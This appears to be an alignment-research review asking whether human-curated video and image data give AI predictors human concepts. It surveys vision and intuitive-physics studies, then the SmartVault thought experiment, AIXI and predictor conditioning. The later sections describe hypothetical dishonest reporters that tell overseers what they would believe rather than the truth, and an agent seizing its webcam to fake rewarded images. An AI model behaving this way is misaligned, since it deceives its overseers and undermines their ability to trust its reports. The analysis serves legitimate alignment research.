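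Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found that training on very crude categories can be enough to produce human-aligned representations. They took the three directions in which an existing network's representations of ImageNet photographs varied most, and split the photographs at the midpoint of each to make eight groups. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict only which group a photograph belonged to, so each photograph had only a three-bit label.

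Networks trained on coarse groups of images resembled higher visual areas, in both people and monkeys, at least as closely as a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. They also came closer to human judgements of which objects are alike than any other model tested, including CLIP and DINOv3. Even with 10,000 training photographs, they beat the 1,000-category network trained on about a million. Networks trained on eight groups that the researchers defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoors or outdoors) also beat the 1,000-category network on the human judgements and equalled it on the brain recordings. But networks trained on groups based on raw pixel values resembled higher visual areas less than an untrained network did.

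All of these networks learned from the same photographs, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training data. It does suggest that a network can score well for similarity to people by separating a few broad categories, such as animals, food and vehicles.

The experiment also casts some doubt on the partial convergence that Raugel and colleagues found in early visual areas. In those areas, the experiment's untrained network was about as similar to the human brain as the trained ones, and in the monkeys' V1 it was the most similar of all. Architecture alone may therefore produce much of the agreement. However, the untrained network used convolution, which builds in some features of early vision, and DINOv3 does not rely on convolution in the same way.

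Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, looked for more detailed agreement. They used 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects, collected by showing people three objects at a time and asking them to pick the odd one out. They first compared people with networks in the usual way, by listing how different each pair of objects is for people and for the network, then correlating the two lists. They also tried a harder test, in which they removed the objects' names and used an algorithm to match the objects from the two sets of differences alone. The algorithm can match a teapot correctly, for example, only if the teapot's pattern of differences from the other objects is distinctive and is the same for people and for the network.

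The table gives typical scores for the usual comparison and results from the better networks for matching.

| Training | Correlation with human judgements | Objects matched correctly | Objects matched to the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone, contrastive | About 0.4 | Chance level | About 15% (chance level) |
| Photographs with category labels | About 0.4 | About 10% | Over 40% |
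| Photographs with captions (CLIP) | About 0.5 | About 20% | About 50% |

The matching test separates the three methods clearly, but the ordinary correlations barely do. A predictor belongs with the networks in the first row, since it gets neither labels nor captions. One of those networks, SEER, was trained on a billion Instagram pictures, all taken and shared by people, yet the algorithm matched at most 1.46% of its objects correctly in any of 500 attempts. Some networks in the second row were first-row networks that matched better after their developers added labels for the same ImageNet photographs. So in this test, photographs framed by people were not enough for detailed agreement with people, which came from words and labels.

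Training on photographs alone did produce coarse agreement with human categories. When Takahashi and colleagues clustered each network's representations, the contrastive networks' clusters matched categories such as animals and vehicles about as well as those of networks trained with labels. But the training method evidently matters a great deal, even when the pictures stay the same. MAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, had a correlation with human judgements of only about 0.1, although it learned from the same ImageNet photographs as networks that scored 0.4. Its training task is the closest in the study to predicting every pixel of a video.

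A low similarity score might understate what a network represents. *Representation Biases* explains that networks represent some features more strongly than others, partly because those features are simpler or more common in the data. A comparison of overall activity can therefore miss a feature that a network represents weakly but could still use. The score also depends on the test pictures. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human fMRI responses. The networks fully captured the lower-level representation of real-world objects but did not do so for artificial objects, which the brain processes with the same circuits.

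### Surprise at impossible events

People expect objects to keep existing when out of sight, to keep their shape and to move along continuous paths. Psychologists study these expectations by showing infants events that violate them, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. An infant who looks longer at the impossible event than at a matching possible one seems to have expected something else.

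In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Quentin Garrido and colleagues gave Meta's V-JEPA a version of this test. The model receives some frames of a video and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. The researchers define surprise as the distance between this prediction and the representation of the real frames, and average it over the video. The videos come in nearly identical pairs, one physically possible and one impossible. The model is right if the impossible video produces more surprise, so guessing would be right half the time.

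V-JEPA was right on 98% of the pairs in IntPhys and 66% in GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and on 62% in InfLevel, which uses real footage. It did best on whether objects persist and keep their shape. A version of it did not do significantly better than an untrained network on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of representations, did little better than an untrained network overall.

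To test how much the data mattered, the researchers trained separate models on each of the three collections that V-JEPA normally learns from together. The model trained on Something-Something, which consists of short clips of particular movements, scored almost at chance. The Kinetics model did better, and the HowTo100M model did best, although nobody had checked the HowTo100M videos one by one. If closer human selection gave models more human ideas about objects, we would expect Kinetics to have done better than HowTo100M.

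HowTo100M is also far bigger, with about 15 years of video compared with about three months for the other two combined, but size can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained on a random thousandth of HowTo100M, or 128 hours, and repeated the videos to keep the total amount of training the same, the model was still right more than 70% of the time on every property they tested in IntPhys. Something-Something has about 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, so it has about as many hours as that subset, or more.

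In another comparison of cut-down versions of HowTo100M, keeping a small number of whole videos generally worked better than keeping only a short middle part of every video. Keeping fewer videos reduces the variety of scenes, while shortening them reduces the variety of movement within each scene. A model may therefore learn more about objects from a few scenes shown in full than from short clips of many. That would fit the idea that a predictor learns to treat something as an object because its parts move together.

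Garrido and colleagues also compared V-JEPA with people on a larger set of IntPhys videos whose answers are private. When judging one video at a time, people misjudged 28% of the videos that tested continuous movement if the violation was visible, and 47% if it was hidden behind something. V-JEPA's error rates were about 8% and 44%. Both made more errors on hidden violations, but this is only weak evidence of shared concepts, because a hidden event would be harder for almost any observer to judge.

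### A harder test

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more realistic set of simulated videos to test models on the principles that objects persist, stay the same, move continuously and remain solid. The scenes have changing shadows and sometimes a moving camera. Most models performed at chance.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, used this benchmark to compare training data. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from three children. Each child wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months, mostly while crawling, sitting or being carried around at home. The researchers compared this model with three others.

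| Model | Training data | Accuracy on IntPhys2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam, 472 hours | 0.50 |
| V-JEPA 2 | VideoMix22M, over 1.7 million hours | 0.52 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Part of HowTo100M, 128 hours | 0.54 |
| People | | 0.96 |

These scores can't show which data are better. The test has 506 pairs of videos, so random guessing would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 in 95% of tests. All four models scored within that range or at its edge.

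The scoring method adds to the uncertainty. For each type of test, Su and colleagues tried several lengths for the opening stretch of video given to the model and reported the best result. A model that guessed at random, with five independent attempts at each of four types and about 126 pairs per type, would have best scores averaging about 0.55. That is higher than any of the models achieved. The real attempts overlap, so the effect is smaller, but it could easily exceed the differences between the models.

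Garrido and colleagues trained the last V-JEPA model in the table on 128 hours of video, and it scored above 70% on the original IntPhys. The same model can therefore seem to understand objects on one test and score near chance on another. Su and colleagues also plotted surprise frame by frame for some of the videos and found almost the same curve for the possible and impossible versions, so small fluctuations could determine which average was higher.

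Later work suggests that the models contain more information than measuring their surprise reveals. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) leaves each model unchanged and trains a small network, called a readout, to detect violations from its representations. With the simplest readout, V-JEPA 2 scored 41% on IntPhys2 and VideoMAE scored 35%. With a readout that can combine information across time, V-JEPA 2 scored 78% and VideoMAE scored 76%. Shuffling the frames lowered these last two scores by about 24 points each, so the readouts were using the order of events.

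Those figures aren't comparable with the surprise scores, because the readouts were trained on labelled examples. They are also imprecise, since every score is a multiple of 1/51, which suggests that the test had only 51 items. Still, changing the readout changed the score by about 40 points, while the two models differed by a single item under the better readout. Researchers who used only one readout could easily mistake a difference in how accessible a concept is for a difference in whether the model has it.

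*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) addresses another weakness of these tests. A model might have a higher prediction error on the impossible video for a reason unrelated to the violation, such as a badly predicted shadow in a corner. The researchers therefore mark where and when each violation becomes visible, and measure error only there. This method should make comparisons between datasets more informative, and they apply it to V-JEPA models trained on children's head-camera footage and on large video collections.

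### What children's cameras provide

Footage from cameras worn on children's heads avoids much of the framing and curation that shape internet video. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained one model design on three collections: 868 hours of BabyView, recorded by 34 young children; about 670 hours of Kinetics; and a varied mixture of about 7,000 hours. The model is given one complete frame and a random 10% of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly provide clues to how things have moved.

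The researchers could use the trained model to find objects without labels. They shifted a small patch of the picture, such as part of a cup, and counted the parts that the model predicted would move with it as one object. The version trained on BabyView found objects about as well as several networks trained on human-drawn outlines, though slightly worse than the best of them. It also correctly judged which of two points was further away more than 90% of the time. It kept most of the performance of the versions trained on more varied video, and a version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did nearly as well on most tasks.

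The researchers supplied the rule that things that move together form an object, but the trained predictor determined which things moved together. This is some of the best evidence that a predictor can learn a basic human concept without a photographer framing each object or a curator picking the clips.

However, the effect of the data depended on the model. Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2 on BabyView. On a test of short interactions between a hand and one or two objects, this version did much worse than the standard V-JEPA 2, which scored nearly 100% in most categories. Their own model scored nearly 100% whether it was trained on BabyView or the larger mixture. The test is quite easy, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame was. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether one dataset was slightly better, just as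 the near-chance scores on IntPhys2 couldn't.

Brain recordings showed a similar pattern. Replacing V-JEPA 2's usual training data with BabyView reduced its ability to predict activity in higher visual areas by 10.4%. The reduction was only 2.1% and 1.5% for the two sizes of Aw and colleagues' model. The poor result that Su and colleagues got from SAYCam may therefore be due as much to V-JEPA as to children's video.

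People still influence the footage from a camera worn by a child. It is full of hands and toys, and the child turns towards things that interest her, even if she isn't trying to take a good picture.

### Cameras on pets

*EgoPet* (Bar, Bakhtiar and colleagues, 2024) contains 84 hours of video from cameras worn by animals. Dogs and cats account for 94% of it, and the rest comes from eagles, turtles and other animals. The researchers found the videos by searching TikTok and YouTube for phrases such as "dog with a GoPro", and a person removed anything that was not from an animal's point of view.

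The EgoPet paper compares the same kind of video model trained on EgoPet, on Kinetics, and on Ego4D, a collection of 3,670 hours from cameras worn by people. One task was to tell whether an animal was interacting with something. The EgoPet model was right 68.4% of the time, the Kinetics model 65.6%, and the Ego4D model 64.8%. With about 700 test clips, gaps this small could be partly chance. The EgoPet model was also better at predicting where an animal would go next.

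In another task, models used video from a walking robot dog's camera to predict the properties of the ground under it. Given eight frames, the EgoPet model had the lowest error for the ground the robot was on (0.184, against 0.192 for Ego4D and 0.196 for Kinetics), but was very slightly worse than both for the ground ahead. Bar and colleagues suggest that pet video helps because it resembles what a robot dog's camera records.

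These results show that animal footage is useful for animal-like tasks, but not whether the model's concepts were any less human. The tests use human categories such as "person" and "cat". The model also learned by imitating the representations of two existing networks, one trained on Kinetics and the other on ImageNet, so it had learned a good deal from human-shaped data before it learned from the dog footage.

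### Molecules and galaxies

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As vision and language models grow, for example, they increasingly agree about which things are similar. If the world leads different learners to the same concepts, AI models used in science should also converge, including those that never see an everyday photograph.

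*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports significant agreement among the representations in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The models take quite different inputs, such as atomic positions or strings of letters that encode a molecule's structure.

But the agreement depends on how researchers measure it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points to conflicting results for Orb-v3 and MACE, two families of models that predict the forces between atoms. One analysis found that their representations aligned strongly. Another compared which materials each model placed closest together and found almost no overlap. Two models can arrange materials similarly overall and still give each material different nearest neighbours, much as the contrastive networks captured broad human categories without matching individual objects.

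Related proteins inherit similar sequences and similar shapes from a common ancestor. A model of sequences and a model of shapes could therefore agree just by grouping relatives together, even if neither had learned how a sequence determines a shape. *From Plato to Aristotle* proposes comparing each model with a simple measure of sequence similarity to see how much of the agreement ancestry explains.

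Astronomy offers a cleaner test of whether the instrument matters, because different telescopes can observe the same galaxies. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) uses such observations to check whether models converge on the underlying physics. Human interest doesn't affect how a galaxy looks, so agreement across instruments would be hard to attribute to photographers' habits.

Scientific models could all learn the same concepts without any human having those concepts, so even perfect convergence among them wouldn't show whether their concepts resemble people's. And if a model's input is a list of atoms, chemists have made the first choice about how to divide the world into things before training begins.

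### The missing experiment

None of these experiments records the same scenes with different sensors and from different viewpoints, trains identical models on each set of recordings, and tests them on something other than human photographs. Researchers could put several cameras in the same homes, streets and woods: a colour camera that someone aims, an identical one fixed in a random direction, an infrared camera and an event camera. They would train every model on the same number of hours of recordings, and repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

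The tests should use images from all of the instruments, so that no model is tested only on the kind it was trained on. For example, the researchers could ask people which parts of randomly chosen scenes belong together, then use the method of Aw and colleagues to find which parts each model predicts will move together. They could also adapt the brain comparison by recording people's brain responses to satellite and cell images and checking whether Raugel and colleagues' photograph-trained model still matched them best.

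If the models trained on different recordings divided the scenes into much the same objects as people did, this would support the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the model trained on footage from the hand-aimed camera matched people's divisions more closely than the other models did, even on scenes that nobody had framed, the camera operator's choices would probably have influenced its concepts.

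## Do human-shaped data undercut thought experiments about predictors of raw observations?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, nobody can say how much a camera operator's choices affect a predictor's concepts. Even if the effect is large, whether it undermines the SmartVault and similar thought experiments depends on what each of them assumes.

### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the objection has two premises and two conclusions.

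1. All the data available for training are human-shaped.
2. Human-shaped data transmit human concepts to the predictors that learn from them.
3. Therefore, a real predictor will not have an alien ontology, meaning one whose concepts are far from any human's.
4. Therefore, thought experiments that assume an alien ontology mislead us about real predictors.

This argument is a reconstruction, though some authors defend parts of it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that language models imitate people's simplified model of the world, rather than the world itself, because they learn from text that people wrote. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) proposes the "Reflection Hypothesis" that a well-trained network's activity mirrors the structure of its training data.

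Neither idea carries over easily to cameras. Someone who writes "the thief took the diamond" has already separated the thief from the diamond, but a frame of video contains only pixels. A network that mirrored all the structure in a video would mirror gravity, shadows and compression blocks as well as the photographer's choices.

All data are human-shaped, but only in the sense that people choose something about every dataset. The claim that human-shaped data transmit human concepts is most plausible for footage like a family video, where a model can reduce its errors by anticipating what people want. So the argument needs a broad sense of "human-shaped" to cover all data and a narrower one to explain how data transmit human concepts.

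Even very human data may not be enough to make a model use human concepts. Few kinds of data are more human-shaped than text, yet Christiano and colleagues chose large language models to illustrate the kind of ontology mismatch that worries them most. They think these models may mostly use human concepts that researchers haven't found yet, but that some of the models' thinking could be alien and have no short explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also points to evidence that humans and machines do not necessarily share concepts.

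The first conclusion also needs more than a general resemblance. Suppose the vault's safety depends on 100 concepts, and each has a 99% chance of corresponding simply to something in the predictor. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 do is about 37%. The vault's search procedure makes the exceptions more dangerous, because it looks through many plans for one whose predicted video people will like. If people can't get an accurate answer about one kind of tampering, the search may well find a plan that uses it.

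### Trees and things that look like trees

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, argues that a predictor could learn human concepts merely to predict people. In Gao's example, the predictor's data include a person who often looks at things and decides whether they are trees. A concept that matches those decisions will help it predict the person. But a good enough fake tree can fool the person, so the useful concept is "what this person will call a tree", including any mistakes.

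Suppose the person walks past 90 real trees and 10 convincing plastic ones, and calls all 100 trees. A predictor that expects the person to say "tree" whenever something looks like a tree makes no errors, while one that expects it only for real trees makes ten. Yet the person is trying to pick out real trees, and would want to correct what they said about the plastic ones after learning some biology.

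Gao imagines a very capable predictor that mostly uses its own concepts but keeps a separate, more human set for predicting what people will do. In the SmartVault, the human set might include a guard's belief that the diamond is safe, while the rest of the predictor could represent the stolen diamond quite differently. Such a predictor would have learned human concepts from human-shaped data, as the objection says, but its best account of what happened to the diamond would not use them.

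Gao does see a hopeful possibility that real trees are also a useful category in the predictor's own account of the world, because some abstractions are universal. But that hope depends on the structure of the world, not on who held the camera. Gao also expects a model's ontology to move further from the human one as the model becomes more capable.

This argument is about what could happen, and there is some evidence that simple concepts turn out better. The model that Aw and colleagues trained on children's head-camera footage learned which parts of a scene move together without needing a model of people's opinions about cups. It is much less clear whether the same would hold for a concept like tampering.

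### Why an unlikely predictor is enough

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder and a breaker.

1. The builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, the part of the system that answers questions about what the predictor knows.
2. The breaker describes a possible predictor for which the training might fail.
3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case.
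4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the training might produce instead.
5. The builder can try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that the training would produce the honest reporter after all.

The predictor in the story only has to be possible. The report says that the training strategy is not allowed to fail if a predictor happens to work this way, "regardless of how likely that is". If the story holds up, the builder has to propose a different training strategy.

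The researchers have practical reasons for such a strict standard. They fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. Simple imagined cases also let them discard bad ideas without waiting for experiments.

In this game, a builder could use the objection to raw data by proposing to train the predictor only on video that people have filmed and selected. The breaker could reply that training might still produce the predictor that has a node for every position in the room, since the choice of videos alone does not rule it out. To win, the builder would have to show that training could never produce that predictor, and evidence that most predictors have fairly human concepts would not be enough.

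The SmartVault thought experiment also never depended on data free of human influence. In it, people install the cameras, judge the predicted videos and supply the answers the reporter learns from, so it already includes most of the human choices it supposedly overlooks.

But a worst-case argument shows only that a training method comes without a guarantee, and methods without guarantees often work, so it isn't a measure of how worried the owners of a real vault should be. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether ontology identification, the task of matching a predictor's concepts to human ones, made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of getting honest answers. If people's choices do bring a predictor's concepts closer to ours, they make a real SmartVault less likely to fail in this way, but they don't refute the thought experiment.

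### Having a concept and answering questions about it

A predictor can contain a human concept and still be hard to get true answers from. Christiano and colleagues count a wrong answer as a failure of the kind they study only if the model understands the question. A model can meet this condition by predicting how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved. The answer must also be clearly wrong, and the model must "know" it is wrong, for example by correctly predicting the effects of a theft while answering that no theft happened. The SmartVault can therefore go wrong even if the predictor has learned exactly what people mean by "diamond".

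More footage of people could even make honest answers harder to get. Suppose developers prefer the simplest reporter that does well in training. If the direct translator takes 5,000 bits to specify and the human simulator takes 20,000 because it includes a model of human reasoning, developers would choose the direct translator, which answers honestly.

Now suppose the predictor has learned from so much footage of people that it already models what they conclude from what they see. The human simulator can reuse that model, and perhaps needs only 1,000 bits to locate it. Even if the same footage shortened the honest translation to 2,000 bits, the human simulator would now be simpler. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that human concepts in the predictor can simplify the human simulator as well as the honest translation.

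Labelling mistakes have a similar effect. If the people who label the training examples sometimes wrongly say that the diamond is safe, a reporter that copies human judgement will reproduce those mistakes and score better than one that gives true answers.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes at the end, and an honest reporter should be able to answer from what the predictor computed earlier about the diamond. They then imagined a robber who tampers with the camera so skilfully that nobody will ever notice, and steals the diamond only later. At the moment of tampering, the predictor may already be able to predict what the owners will believe, but not yet whether the robber will go through with the theft. A reporter that answers as early as possible could therefore learn to report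 the owners' belief.

The IntPhys2 results show a milder form of the difficulty. The simplest readout missed information about impossible events that a better readout found in the same model. Both readouts were trained on labelled examples, but nobody has reliable labels for tampering that no human can detect.

### What would agreement show about the world?

Human-shaped data creates a different problem for supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Suppose a predictor trained on online videos learns a concept of a bottle that matches ours. The structure of the world could explain this, as Wentworth argues. But people also tend to film one bottle at a time, in the middle of the picture. These choices are a confound, because they could also explain the match and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

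An example with invented probabilities shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose you first think the two explanations are equally likely, and then find that a model's concepts agree with people's.

| Training data | Chance of agreement if the world explains shared concepts | Chance of agreement if human choices explain them | Probability of the first explanation after seeing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
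| Video that people framed and selected | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Video from cameras that nobody aimed | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Agreement after training on ordinary video hardly helps to decide between the two explanations, since we would expect it under both. It is less likely after training on footage that nobody framed, but would be much stronger evidence if it occurred.

Much of the published evidence resembles the first row. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites the finding that networks trained on ImageNet and on Places-365, a collection of pictures of places, learn similar representations. People took the photographs in both collections. The paper also notes that if a network's structure mainly reflects its data, researchers who study networks may really be studying that data and whatever produced it.

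*Representing Beauty* (2025) argues that networks don't agree only because their datasets or architectures are alike, since networks and human brains also converge on similar representations. This is a fair point against photographers' habits as the whole explanation, because people don't learn to see from Flickr photographs. But the people in these studies live among the same kinds of streets, kitchens and dogs that appear in the photographs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also acknowledges that how closely networks match brains remains controversial.

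A weaker form of the hypothesis allows for the confound. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes the claim that all sufficiently large neural systems develop universal concepts, "perhaps" on condition that they share an environment, training data or a task. If that condition is necessary, models may share our concepts only as long as we train them on data like ours. The owners of a SmartVault might not care why the predictor has a concept of a diamond, but they would care if their next system learned mainly from infrared sensors or from its own experience and the concept disappeared.

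The confound also weakens the sceptics' case. The older networks that struggled with chairs in unusual places had learned mostly from the chairs that people like to photograph, so their failures do not show that the world lacks a natural category of chairs.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth says his main disagreement with Yudkowsky is over natural abstractions, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. He quotes Yudkowsky's view that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If that is right, Wentworth says, people cannot count on an AI to follow instructions, because a faithful translation of human concepts might be too long to fit inside the system. He thinks there is about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

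Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than the quotation. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expects some overlap with human concepts where those concepts serve purely to predict the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about action, and the least in concepts that depend on the mind that holds them, such as "easy to understand". An AI might lack that concept because it experiences nothing like effort. He thinks human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) are largely of this last kind.

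Human-shaped data could fill some of that gap. Videos show people frowning over instructions and giving up, so a predictor could learn what people find easy to understand even if it finds nothing easy or hard itself. Another commenter says a system that has to predict people will probably also represent what they want, because treating them as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. But the commenter sees little reason in this to expect the AI to want the same things.

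Wentworth's mathematics doesn't settle the dispute either. Critics object that one of his theorems holds only for infinitely many variables, but people want to apply it to rooms containing a finite number of things.

### An agent that wants diamonds

Some thought experiments go further than the SmartVault and involve a learner with unlimited computing power. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* asks how to program such an agent to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond could be described as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the programmers may not know what carbon is ultimately made of. Even if they do, they may be unable to find the carbon in the agent's model of the world.

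The standard example of an unlimited agent is AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. Suppose AIXI observes the world through a webcam. The programmers know that each program's output is a prediction of the webcam's data, but they have no general way to interpret the rest of the program. Even if a program contained a complete model of every atom in the room, they would not know which part of it represented the diamonds.

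Human choices affect the data because people built the webcam, but the webcam's format only helps people read the predicted pictures. An agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds could still take control of the webcam and show itself such pictures.

Arbital also describes an agent, AIXI-atomic, whose programmers force it to think in human terms, which is a stronger human influence than anything in its data. The agent is meant to make diamonds, and it considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, as in the physics of about 1900. Its programmers can find the carbon in any hypothesis because each one lists the atoms and their bonds. Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, which no simple universe of this kind can explain. The simplest explanation it can consider is an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to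 the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and nobody knows what it would do in ours.

The objection does not undercut this thought experiment, where the difficulty is finding a rule that locates diamonds in any accurate model of the world. Data shaped by human choices do not provide such a rule. AIXI-atomic even starts with a human ontology, and it goes wrong because that ontology does not fit the universe.

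Human choices matter more for agents with limited computing power. According to Arbital, a realistic agent would probably use a map of the world with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. Training on data about things people care about could make the map more likely to include wings and diamonds. That makes trouble less likely at the start. But the agent may later find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, probably long before it discovers new physics, according to Arbital.

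### Three frames of a falling apple

In Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message", stars begin to flicker in a code, and a world full of geniuses spends decades working out what it means. They gradually infer the physics of another universe and eventually outwit the slow-thinking aliens who sent the message. The people stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky also claims in the story that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might think Newton's theory more likely.

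The objection that the data aren't raw also misses the story's main point. The message isn't raw either, because the aliens compose the pictures, choose the code and later try to teach the humans a word for "rock". The humans use these choices as extra clues to work out how the aliens think. A superintelligence could learn about us in the same way from the design of a webcam.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal raises a more damaging objection to the claim about the apple. He accepts that a few frames could reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further across the picture than marks near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. But each further frame adds less, and after 2,000 frames you would learn almost nothing new from another one.

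The frames don't contain the evidence the AI would need to prefer Newton's theory. Newton says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. If each weighs 0.1 kilograms and they are half a metre apart, the pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The AI could explain the fall more simply by supposing that the ground attracts things, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object vastly heavier than anything in the picture. The AI would be even less able to find the evidence that favours general relativity over Newton, because it came from precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun.

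titotal concludes that observations have to be fit for purpose. To measure the pull between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. A camera that happens to be pointing at an orchard will not do the same job by accident. People's choices about data can therefore be what makes a law of nature possible to learn.

He also admits to a trick, which is that the pictures of an apple and some grass at the start of his essay are computer-generated, by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. No amount of intelligence could derive general relativity from those pictures, because whoever made them never put it in. The objection is stronger here than against any of the other thought experiments, since human choices determine whether the fact is in the data at all.

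titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would rank the right theories highly, but Yudkowsky may have meant only that it would think of the equations. titotal's argument makes the stronger claim very unlikely but barely affects the weaker one. It also gives little evidence about whether the AI's concepts would be alien. An AI that has seen only three frames may have strange ideas about apples because it knows so little, while real predictors learn from millions of hours of video.

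*Alien message contest solution* describes an informal test of how well people can decode strange data. The organiser wrote a program that repeatedly took two numbers, x and y, from the front of a queue and added three new ones to the back:

(x, y) → (xy + 1, x − y, y − x)

For example, 1.5 and 0.5 would produce 1.75, 1 and −1. To keep the numbers from growing too large, the program halved any above 2 or below −2 and returned them to the queue. Contestants received only the file of numbers. They had two weeks to work out where it came from and did so in two days.

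Human choices had made the task easier. The file stored its numbers in a standard computer format, which the contestants recognised, and the organiser later regretted not using something more alien. The file also recorded everything the program did, whereas a camera records only a small part of what happens around it. So the contest supports Yudkowsky's view that intelligence can learn a lot from unfamiliar data, but only for complete data in a format the solvers already knew.

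### Predictors that have to find their own camera

An ideal predictor also has to work out how its observations relate to the world. A program that simulates a whole universe predicts nothing until it says where in that universe the camera is and how the camera turns light into numbers. For AIXI-atomic, Arbital avoids this difficulty by giving the agent a fixed rule that converts simulated light into webcam data. Without such a rule, the length of a program is roughly

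L = L(world) + L(observation function)

where both lengths are in bits. An ideal predictor of this kind gives each program that fits the data a weight proportional to 2 to the power −L, so every extra bit halves the weight.

Human choices are then one more thing for the program to describe. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 clips, and each needs about 90 bits to specify its place, direction and starting second. Listing these separately takes 90,000 bits. If a 5,000-bit description of what people like to film reduces each clip to 60 bits, the total falls to 65,000, and the shorter program has 2^25,000 times the weight of the longer one. With only 100 clips, including the description would raise the total from 9,000 bits to 11,000.

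Given enough data, an ideal predictor would learn what interests people, as the objection claims. But the formula favours short programs, whether or not anyone can read them. The predictor's description of human interests could take a form that no person would recognise, and its description of the world could be written in terms of fields or particles. The objection therefore doesn't address the worry that we could not understand what the predictor had learned.

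### Predicting how the data were collected

Hubinger and colleagues include human choices in the problem from the start. They ask whether people who can't read a powerful predictor's internal knowledge could still use it safely by giving it a carefully chosen observation and asking what would come next. For example, they might give it the title page of an excellent research paper and have it predict the rest.

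This method can specify only what the predictor's "camera" shows, which includes all the steps that turn the world into training data. One can ask for a future in which the video shows a diamond, but not directly for one in which the diamond is there. More observations help, such as the same paper appearing on several days along with expert reviews, but each could also be fake.

The predictor also has to infer when data collection stopped. If it concludes that everything it is meant to predict dates from before 2023, it may treat an article dated 2050 as fiction written earlier. Hubinger and colleagues found hints of this in a version of GPT-3.5, which often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had accepted the same text with an earlier date. The evidence is weak, because the model also accepted a report of snow in New York in July as authentic.

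Filtering can cause a similar problem. Suppose developers want a model to predict what researchers would write in a world where some breakthrough has already happened. They could remove every document that contradicts the breakthrough, hoping the model will make predictions as if it had happened. But a good enough model might infer that someone had removed those documents, and predict what the filter would let through instead of what the researchers would write.

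The objection to raw data supports this thought experiment. The more human choices affect the data, the more modelling those choices improves a predictor's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues also expect a language model to represent the surroundings of the people who write its text in more detail than distant parts of the world, which makes it more likely to learn some familiar concepts. They still want to train predictors that represent their cameras in fixed, physical terms. If the vault's predictor represented its camera as whatever ends up in the recorded file, a request for a video of a safe diamond could lead it to predict that somebody will edit the file.
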